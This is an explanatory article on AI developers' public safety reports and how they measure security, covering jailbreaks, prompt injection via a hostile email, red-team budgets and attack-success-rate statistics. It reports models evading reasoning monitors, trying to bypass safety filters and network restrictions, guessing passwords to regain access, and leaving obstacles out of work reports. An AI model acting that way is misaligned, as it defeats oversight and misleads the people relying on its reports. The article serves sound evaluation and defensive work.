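# Public safety reports for AI systems: what they disclose about security, and what they should measure

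## What is a public safety report, and what does "security" mean in one?

A public safety report is a document in which the developer of an AI model describes how it tested the model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, what it found and what it did about the risks. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and increasingly operate other software for users. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all publish such reports. The developer usually runs the tests itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, with contributions from external testers.

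### Four kinds of document

A *model card* states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. The developer publishes it with the model, mainly for people who may use the model or build on it. Google DeepMind still publishes model cards, and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes their purpose as providing essential information on a model, including its known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance.

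A *system card* covers the model together with its safeguards, as customers use them in a product. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a different level of protection. A description of the model alone would not show which requests each product refuses. System cards also come out at release, and their readers include researchers, policymakers and customers.

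A *safety framework* is a developer's standing policy, not tied to any one model, on which capabilities count as dangerous and what protections they trigger. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists three core tasks for such policies: identifying the capability levels at which an unprotected model could pose severe risk, detecting when a model reaches them, and preparing protections in advance. Developers revise these policies over time, and Google DeepMind lists four versions of its own since May 2024. Regulators and outside researchers can judge a company's actions against its framework, because it records what the company committed to do before it had a particular model to sell.

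A periodic *risk report* covers all of a developer's current models. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports under its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each one explains how the models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the protections relate to one another. When Anthropic releases a new model, it uses the model's system card, rather than a new Risk Report, to explain whether the model changes the last report's conclusions.

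The documents depend on one another, as the passage on weapons in the Opus 5 system card shows. Anthropic's framework defines a threshold, CB-1, which a model passes if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In the system card, Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 passes, treats it as though it does, and lists the protections that follow. Anthropic calls the remaining risk low but not negligible, and refers readers to the Risk Report for the reasons, which the card does not give.

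In practice, companies don't use these names consistently, so it is better to check what a document covers than to rely on its title. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) refers to the document as "this model card". The list of corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a change from "model card" to "system card", dated February 6, but in an entry from February 10 the company again calls the previous model's document a model card. The comparison in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* includes Meta's "Safety & Preparedness Report" for its Muse Spark model. Microsoft issues Transparency Notes, which Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, regard as system cards under a different name.

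Developers customarily publish a safety report when they release a model, but they sometimes fail to. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although the company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A Google spokesperson described the card as "forthcoming". Developers may also add to a card after publishing it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) extends a card from September to another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

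### From two pages to two hundred

Public safety reports grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Mitchell and colleagues were concerned that models worked less well for some groups than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers couldn't see this in the documentation available at the time. The paper therefore asked developers to state what a model was for and to break its results down by group, and it included two sample cards, for programs that detect smiling faces and toxic comments. None of the template's nine sections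 covers deliberate attacks on a model.

Meta moved from documenting models to documenting systems in February 2022. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), includes the argument Meta's researchers gave. They wrote that models rarely work alone, and that the same kind of image classifier may flag harmful content in one product and help choose which posts people see in another. In *System Cards Go Hard*, Fakier says OpenAI's 2022 document for the image generator DALL·E 2 may be the first actual system card, but acknowledges that Meta used the term earlier.

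For language models, the pattern began in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which ran to about 60 pages. OpenAI noted that it would often analyse the whole system, including measures outside the model such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It engaged more than 50 experts to probe GPT-4 and compared an early version with minimal protections to the version it launched. Deliberate misuse was a main subject, although the original template had no section for it.

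The reports have since grown several times over. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) counts 14 pages in Google's model card for that model and 217 in a separate safety and security report. He approves of the split but complains that some scores in the longer document left him with "no way to tell what they meant", so length alone is a poor sign of how much a reader will learn.

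### One hostile email

An everyday example can explain most of the vocabulary of security testing. An office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise her unread mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction she can't see on her screen to send the company's recent internal correspondence to an outside address. The assistant has to read the message to summarise it. If it follows the instruction as though she had given it, the attack has worked, even though she did nothing wrong, and she may never find out. Anthropic uses nearly this example to define *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in content a model reads make it act for an attacker instead of its user.

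In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker. Suppose she wants the assistant to write a message that will trick colleagues out of their passwords, which it should refuse to do. An input that gets it to help anyway is a jailbreak. Anthropic applies the term to wordings that a person types, and also to purpose-built software and groups of cooperating models.

The *surface* is the setting in which the assistant encounters untrusted content. Here it is an inbox, but for the same model it could be a web browser, a coding tool or a desktop. Surfaces differ in where an attacker can hide text and what actions the assistant can take, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

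A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents or detects harmful use. The developer of the email assistant can train the model to ignore instructions in incoming emails. It can also screen each email before the model acts on it, and block suspicious actions the model tries to take. Anthropic combines screening and blocking in some products, reasoning that an attack then has to get past both.

*Red teaming* means attacking the assistant to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In 2023 OpenAI borrowed a definition that stresses structured effort and an attacker's mindset, but admitted in a footnote that it was using the term loosely and was working towards clearer language, partly to avoid false assurances. That caution still applies because people use the term for very different amounts of work. One outside firm spent roughly 100 hours red teaming the cyber safeguards of Opus 5 and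 another spent around 16, and some of the attackers were automated programs.

A person or a program must then decide whether each attack succeeded, and that judge is called the *grader*. If the correspondence reached the outside address, a simple program can confirm it. But the assistant might have drafted the message without sending it, or obeyed only half of the instruction. The grader's definition of success determines whether such cases count, and therefore affects the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed. Other questions have no mechanical answer. To decide whether GPT-4's replies contained unwanted content, for example, OpenAI used a mix of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human analysis.

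### Security against whom?

"Security" in these reports can mean resistance to jailbreaks, resistance to prompt injection, or protection of the model itself from theft. In a jailbreak, the user misuses the model, and the harm usually falls on other people. In prompt injection, a third party hijacks the model, and the user is the likely victim. Theft targets the developer, and the thief is mainly after the model's *weights*, the numbers fixed in training that determine its behavior. A thief with a copy can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters and monitoring. Anthropic lists controls against weight theft and rapid responses to jailbreaks as separate items among its protections against weapons misuse.

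These protections cannot replace one another. An output filter on the developer's servers doesn't work on stolen weights running elsewhere, and securing the servers doesn't protect the model from malicious instructions in an email. Test results can also diverge, so there is no single answer to whether Claude Opus 5 is "more secure" than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On a benchmark of prompt injections, Anthropic found that the probability of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In the same system card, the share of harmful requests that the model handled harmlessly also fell, from 97.46% to 96.34%, when testers used it without product-specific instructions. Those were direct requests rather than jailbreaks, so they are only a rough guide to how well the model resists a determined user.

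### Capability is not robustness

Tests of hacking skill often appear near these results, but they measure what the model could do for an attacker who had its full cooperation. ExploitBench, which Anthropic ran on Opus 5, gives the model 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each one into a working attack. Over repeated trials, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8 and 132 for the stronger Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off its production safeguards for the test.

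A high score here means more danger. It doesn't measure robustness, because the testers asked the model to hack and didn't try to trick or hijack it. They remove the safeguards to see what the model can do without them, and OpenAI gave much the same reason in 2023 for describing GPT-4's risks through its early version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection in a chapter called "Robustness" and dangerous capabilities in a later one called "Preparedness". The Opus 5 card puts both hacking benchmarks and attacks on the safeguards in a chapter called "Cyber", which makes it easy to misread whether a high score is good or bad.

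A model's skill at hacking and its resistance to attack don't predict each other. Opus 5 is a far better hacker than Opus 4.8 and is also harder to hijack. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the two new models the company's most capable yet for cybersecurity tasks, but reports that OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries after observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Both statements come from the card's highlights, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

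The size of the risk depends on both jailbreak resistance and the model's capabilities. A jailbreak is only as useful to an attacker as the help it unlocks, and when Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity, it considers how much the technique adds to what the attacker could already do with existing tools. The same drop in jailbreak resistance is therefore more serious in a model that can write exploits than in one that cannot.

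### What a reader might decide

Mitchell and colleagues expected organisations to use model cards to decide whether to adopt a model, policymakers to use them to understand how a system might fail, and people affected by a model to use them to pursue remedies. Present-day reports have much the same readers, who need different parts of them. A company considering the email assistant for its staff should look for prompt injection results on a comparable surface, with the safeguards it will actually receive. Jailbreak resistance matters less to this company than to a firm that opens the same model to the public, because the company's users are its own employees. A legislator weighing new duties for developers has more use for the capability tests, the jailbreak results and the information on how the weights are protected, because these bear on people who never chose to use the product.

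An investigator can start with the report. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, suggested this in a comment, quoted by NTIA, about how model cards could help regulators. Investigators have reason to ask questions if the framework makes a promise that the system card doesn't address, or if the developer doesn't publish a card when expected.

All of these readers will want to compare developers, but the reports make this difficult. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, observe that laboratories often test different things, and that even on a shared benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. NTIA had already pointed out in 2024 that such differences make it hard to tell obfuscation from ignorance. A buyer who finds no prompt injection figure in a report cannot know whether the developer skipped the test or withheld the result.

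## What do current reports contain, and how do developers differ?

Anthropic's card for Opus 5, dated July 24, 2026, is a useful example because it is long and covers many kinds of test. Its longest chapters cover general capabilities (43 pages), alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends (41), and the model's own welfare (29). The chapters on Anthropic's framework, hacking, harmful requests and agents total 66 pages, of which only about ten report how well the model and its filters resist jailbreaks and prompt injection.

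### Inside the Opus 5 card

Unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, the results in its report come from the final snapshot of the model (a copy saved at one point in its training), with safeguards included. Most of the security results depart from this default. Anthropic ran the hacking tests without its production safeguards, and the tests of harmful requests without the real-time checks it applies to customers' conversations. It measured jailbreak resistance on an earlier snapshot, although it is confident that the results represent the final model.

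The word "safeguards" is also ambiguous. In the statement of the default, it seems to include the training that teaches a model to refuse, but in later chapters it usually means the filters and monitoring around the model. Readers therefore have to check the conditions of each test separately.

The framework chapter compares Opus 5 with the thresholds in Anthropic's standing policy. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and that it was not close to replacing the company's own researchers. On automated tests relevant to the weapons judgement, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic gave more weight to other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model. The company says it may skip its most laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps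 people with a dangerous task, when a model doesn't advance the frontier of capability.

The cyber chapter opens with five tests of hacking skill. In one of them, an in-house test called OSS-Fuzz, the model searches open-source programs for flaws and tries to exploit them. Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 reached the top score on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a full working exploit in 131 of 250 trials and Mythos 5 in 221. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 finds vulnerabilities nearly as well as Mythos 5 but is much worse at exploiting them.

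The chapter also reprints findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, that differ from Anthropic's own. AISI had an early version of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks and judged that it performed similarly to Mythos 5. One possible reason for the difference is that AISI built its networks around common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, which may require less original exploit writing than Anthropic's tests. The executive summary mentions AISI's work but gives only the conclusion that Opus 5 falls short of Mythos 5, without saying that AISI found otherwise.

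Anthropic's filters let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is routine work for defenders, but block the same search in compiled programs, where it is more often an attacker's technique. To test whether people can get around the filters, Anthropic had a language model without safeguards attack the protected model. The attacking model could make up to 400 calls, see when the filters blocked it, and go back and try another approach. A program checked whether it had achieved each harmful goal. Anthropic calls the attack success rate "very low" and gives the rates only in a chart.

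Three outside firms attacked the same protections. Trajectory Labs completed one of the sample tasks with prompts written specifically for that task, but found no new universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. 10a Labs completed none in 16 hours of work. Gray Swan, which develops automated attack tools, made 150 attempts per task and also completed none. These results are more informative than the in-house chart because readers learn who attacked, roughly how hard they tried and what they achieved, though a failed 16-hour attempt is only weak evidence that the protections work.

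The chapter on harmful requests shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on the product around it. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives a model before the user types anything. The model responded appropriately throughout 69% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, and 90% with the one used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Both estimates have a margin of error of nine points, but a similar gap appeared in child safety, where the rate rose from 86% to 99%. A company that builds its own product on Opus 5 starts from the lower figures, and Anthropic encourages such companies to add comparable protections.

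The instructions increased over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, from 0.09% to 0.47%. A report that gave only the share of harmful requests handled safely would not show this increase, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on that measure.

For agents, Anthropic reports misuse by the user separately from prompt injection. Opus 5 refused 89% of malicious requests when it worked as a coding agent and 93.75% when it operated a computer. The prompt injection tests combine a fixed attack set with adaptive attacks on coding tools, desktops and browsers, and Anthropic gives the adaptive results with and without extra safeguards. Previous cards also included results from a live contest in which outsiders attacked Anthropic's latest model. The Opus 5 card lacked these results at launch because Anthropic was still setting up the contest, but the company promised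 to add them later.

Some security findings appear in the alignment chapter, where readers might not look for them. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In one case, an intermediate snapshot that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. These cases involved no outside attacker, so jailbreak and prompt injection tests would not have detected them.

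Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of this chapter with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found no misrepresentations in the claims it checked, but it flagged that the draft omitted how Opus 5 behaves when directing other AI agents and understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft and published the review. The objections were specific enough to be useful, although a model from the same company is not an independent auditor.

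The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 keeps at least four of the hacking tests from the July card for Opus 5. The larger change is that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The July card had called the alignment risk from Opus 5 very low, so someone who reads only that card gets a judgement that the company revised within weeks.

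### How OpenAI arranges its card

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model. The robustness chapter, on jailbreaks and prompt injection, is about four pages long. The chapter on monitorability, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, runs from page 43 to page 70 in OpenAI's PDF. It reports the unfavourable findings that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it sometimes evaded monitoring when testers pushed it to.

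OpenAI tested jailbreak resistance in two ways, both without the filters it uses in production. The first test used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI recorded how often Astra refused to help. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra could not have learned that model's attack patterns directly. In the second, adaptive test, attackers revised their approach over several turns, and Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt within the set limit.

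The headline figure in a separate OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*, is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests resemble the fixed set in the card, the comparison is biased in Astra's favor. OpenAI says it expects older models to score lower on the fixed set because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat them. Nobody had yet tuned those prompts against Astra.

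Absolute rates are also hard to interpret when the developer picks difficult cases. OpenAI builds its tests of harmful requests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. Anthropic's harmful-request set includes many clear violations of its usage policy, so a lower score for an OpenAI model might mean only that its test requests were harder.

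OpenAI keeps a change log at the top of the card. By the end of September the log had six entries, covering health scores that OpenAI corrected after finding a misconfigured test, a comparison chart it removed to reduce confusion, and appendices on further products. Keeping this log is good practice. Because the card changes, anyone who quotes it should give the date they read it.

OpenAI's newest flagship card covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It is dated November 17, the launch date given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The assessment of dangerous capabilities, which was the tenth chapter of the September card, now comes right after the account of how OpenAI uses the models internally. The highlights, which thezvi quotes, again include unwelcome findings. GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning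 in some tests, and both new models more often leave out known obstacles when they report on their work.

The companies' reports still differ in length. In an earlier review, *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. That is one reader's reaction, but OpenAI's card also has fewer pages on robustness.

### Two cards side by side

The table compares the main security results in the cards for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

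| | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | With the model, July 24, 2026 | With the model, September 3, 2026; revisions up to September 29 |
| Jailbreak results | Automated attacker: "very low" success, rates in a chart. Outside testers: one task completed | Share of attacks refused, by risk area; 91.5% for cyber in a separate post |
| Prompt injection results | 2.0% chance of a success within 15 attempts, on 1,130 fixed attacks; separate adaptive tests | 8.5% chance of a success within 15 attempts, on 1,810 fixed attacks; separate in-house automated tests |
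| Surfaces | Coding, tool use, computer use, browser | Coding, tool use, computer use |
| Attempt budget | Jailbreaks: 400 calls in-house, 150 attempts per task for Gray Swan. Prompt injection: 1, 10 and 15 for fixed attacks; 10 or 200 per scenario for adaptive ones | Jailbreaks: results plotted against the number of attempts. Prompt injection: 1, 10 and 15 |
| Safeguards outside the model | Jailbreaks: on. Prompt injection: off for fixed attacks, both ways for adaptive ones | Jailbreaks: off. Prompt injection: on for the 1,810 fixed attacks |
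| Absolute rates or improvement only | Absolute for prompt injection, with earlier Claude models and rivals for comparison | Absolute, with earlier OpenAI models for comparison |
| Outside testers | AISI, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | Gray Swan, AISI, Apollo Research |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak results measure different things. Anthropic attacked its model with the filters in place, which is close to what a criminal would face. OpenAI attacked the model alone, which is closer to measuring the protection that would remain if someone got past the filters. Each company could also publish results for the kind of test the other ran. Without both, a reader can't tell whether a good result comes from the model or from the filters.

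Both prompt injection figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark and allow 15 attempts, but OpenAI used a larger collection that included attacks from a later contest. Such differences affect the results. GPT-5.6 Sol has an attack success rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Opus 5 may well be harder to hijack than Astra, because the gap between them is large and OpenAI had its safeguards on, but these figures don't reliably measure how much harder.

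Comparing models over time is difficult even within one company. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that scores for older models may differ from those in earlier cards. Both also drop tests that their models nearly always pass. Anthropic has retired one public prompt injection benchmark, and OpenAI has retired two of its own tests. This makes sense for developers looking for remaining weaknesses, but outsiders lose the series of scores that would show whether security was improving. The most reliable comparison is between models in the same table of the same card.

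### Google, Meta and xAI

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared documents from all five developers, though for an earlier generation of models, and found large differences in emphasis. Google's material on Gemini 3 combined safety tests with sections on training data, architecture and sustainability. Meta gave much of its space for Llama 4 to environmental footprint, fine-tuning and community governance, but also covered safeguards and critical risks. xAI concentrated on refusals, resistance to adversarial inputs and capabilities with both harmful and legitimate uses. The researchers judged that OpenAI had the most extensive safety evaluations, including red teaming by several outside organisations, and that Anthropic gave the most detailed reports on whole systems.

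The formats have changed since then. Google now splits its material on Gemini 4 Argon between two documents, so a buyer who opens only the model card may miss most of what the company has published.

Some reports include figures for competitors' models. Anthropic ran the prompt injection benchmark from the Opus 5 card on Muse Spark and found a 16.5% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, the lowest rate for any model outside the Claude family. It also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but warned that the result was not directly comparable, because Gemini had been a target in the contest that supplied the attacks. Such figures are useful when a developer's own are hard to compare, but Anthropic had an interest in the outcome and tested rivals' models through their public services, where it couldn't tell which extra safeguards were active.

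### A count of Chinese releases

According to The Indian Express, the California research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the newspaper does not explain the remaining 13.

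SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model as disclosure, on subjects such as harmful output, jailbreak resistance, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It didn't count general claims that a company had trained or evaluated its model for safety. The companies may have run other tests and kept the results private, so the figures cover only published results.

SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies that is comparable to the 3.6% for the nine Chinese companies. Those nine averaged about 95 releases each, so the total must include many models that were not flagships. American developers also publish their long reports for only some of their major launches. A fair comparison would apply the same definition to every American release, or look only at flagships on both sides.

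SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish assessments in these areas. This finding covers only frontier models, so the difference is not a result of counting minor models.

### Scoring the documents

Most documentation from developers other than the leading companies is much shorter. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and rated each card's coverage of 11 subjects as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance measures. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model works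 inside.

The 65% for Hugging Face and the 3.6% that SemiAnalysis found come from different samples and use different definitions. A sentence of reassurance about safety could count as a mention on Hugging Face, while SemiAnalysis required an actual result. Any statistic on how many developers "disclose safety information" depends heavily on what counts as disclosure.

Mamirov and colleagues also found that the documents had no common structure. The Hugging Face cards and the five leading developers' documents used 947 different section names, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. This makes it hard for a person, and harder for a program, to find the same fact in two documents.

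In a separate exercise, they scored the public documentation of 50 models out of 100 points. A program searched the web for information on each subject, and three language models judged by majority vote how complete it was. The exercise cost less than $3. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Documentation lost the most points on deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety. On deception, it lost 148 of a possible 200 points across the 50 models.

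Readers can learn little about security from the scores. The scheme gives up to four points for information on jailbreaks, two for adversarial robustness and one for red teaming results, and it has no separate entry for prompt injection. It also rewards completeness rather than good results or sound methods, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a weak test in detail. The paper shows signs of haste too, since the text refers to 23 scored subsections but the published scheme lists 36. The broad gap between large and small providers is probably real, but small differences between companies deserve little weight.

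The May 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index used information that developers supplied directly. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives depth and accuracy, but it relies on companies to cooperate and to report on themselves. They based their own scores only on what anyone could find online, arguing that regulators and customers have to work with the same material. However, a search program can miss information that is online and mark it as absent.

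## How is an attack success rate calculated, and what can it show?

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If testers attack an email assistant 200 times and succeed 6 times, the rate is 3%. A developer could also report this result as 97% robustness, which is the same information but leaves a different impression. An improvement from 97% to 99% robustness sounds slight, but it cuts successful attacks by two-thirds.

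A single document can report both refusal rates, where higher is better, and attack success rates, where lower is better. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 says the model refused 88.39% of malicious computer-use tasks, then gives attack success rates a few pages later. It helps to convert everything to failures. For example, Opus 4.5 did not refuse 13 of the 112 tasks, or 11.61%.

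### Choosing what to count

An attack success rate can vary greatly depending on what testers count. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, a rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The average rate per user session was 12.7%. The contest also had 44 target behaviours, such as leaking private data, and attackers eventually got every model to exhibit all of them, so the rate per behaviour was 100%.

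All three figures are correct. The lowest describes a typical attempt, while the highest describes what a large group competing for prize money can achieve in a month. The rate can also be calculated per attacker. Of the three outside firms that attacked the cyber protections of Claude Opus 5, one completed a task, a rate of 33%, although three firms are too few to support any general claim.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 is unusually helpful because it reports the attack success rate both per attempt and per scenario. In a test of prompt injection in coding tools, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios, or 32.5%. The rate per attempt matters more if an attacker realistically gets one chance, and the rate per scenario matters more if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. The two rates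 can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Mythos 5 in the same test, the rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. These differences are small enough to be chance, but a developer that published only one of the rates could report either an improvement or a deterioration.

Testers must also decide which attempts to include in the total. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic counted only the attacks that a model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and some never reach the page with the hidden instructions. Counting every planted attack would make a model look secure just because it missed that page. For the Opus 5 browser test, Anthropic instead chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack.

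Success is the hardest part to define. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that other researchers had used to compare jailbreaks. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be acceptable. The earlier researchers had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and treated them as evidence of weak protection. Many of those successes were probably answers to reasonable questions.

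### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails can often try again, so testers commonly report the chance of at least one success within a fixed number of attempts, *k*. If every attempt has the same probability of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent (one failure does not make the next more or less likely), the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

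1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack's chance of working at least once grows quickly with repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of working has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The first method was allowed 392 replies per request and the second only one. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to testing a new drug by its patients' survival after two years and the old drug by survival after three. The first method may still be better, but these scores can't establish that.

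They also checked how much an attacker gains from repetition alone. They sent each of the 160 unaltered requests to an older Meta model 50 times, with settings that made its replies more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The original study had reported 31% for a single try, and 88% for the best of its jailbreaks with about 50 tries. The graders differed, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but the sophisticated method may have added little beyond repetition.

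The formula is less reliable for predicting the success rate at many attempts from the rate at one. Claude Opus 4.5 is a good test case because Anthropic published its rates on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduces the figures for five models in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The table compares them with the formula's predictions from each model's one-attempt rate.

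| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, published | 10 attempts, predicted | 100 attempts, published | 100 attempts, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |

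The prediction is too high for every model. For Opus 4.5, the error grows from less than 5 percentage points at 10 attempts to about 36 at 100. This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. The 4.7% for Opus 4.5 is an average over scenarios in which attacks often work and scenarios in which they almost never do. An attacker soon succeeds in the easy scenarios, and further attempts there add nothing to the total. The remaining scenarios are hard, and another 50 attempts at them may achieve very little.

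A simple calculation shows that this explanation is sufficient. Suppose that attacks can never succeed in 37% of the scenarios, and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the other 63%. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7%. Within 10 attempts, the attacker succeeds in 34% of all scenarios, and within 100 attempts in 63%. These rates almost exactly match the published curve. But many other mixtures would fit three data points about as well, so the match doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are safe. For example, 100 attempts cannot distinguish an unbreakable scenario from one that would take 10,000 attempts to break.

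The Opus 5 card contains a more extreme case. In the computer-use test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic reports that 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, which is about 15. If each attempt had had the same chance of success, the formula predicts at least one success in about nine of the scenarios. But all of the successes came from a single scenario, so the success rate was about 7.5% there and zero in the other 13. The 0.54% average doesn't show this difference, which matters to someone deploying the model because one serious weakness is a different problem from a small risk everywhere.

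For the same reason, a one-attempt rate can't reliably rank models by how well they resist a persistent attacker. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were nearly equal at one attempt, but Gemini was four points worse at 100. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect directly when they varied the settings that control how random a model's replies are. Across most settings, the average chance of success on one try stayed near 20%, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness. More randomness gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none, and small chances add up over 49 tries.

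A single figure at a high *k* has the opposite weakness, because it can make models that differ in robustness look equally weak. On the benchmark built from the 2025 contest, attacks succeeded against most models on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts, although success rates at one attempt ranged from about 20% to 60%, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Developers should publish several points on the curve, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5, and readers shouldn't extrapolate beyond the last point.

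### What a zero means

In the browser test for Opus 5, testers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks with auto mode on, a setting whose safeguards screen incoming content and block dangerous actions. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder, a technology news site, ran a headline saying that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection, though its article noted that the result applied only with auto mode on.

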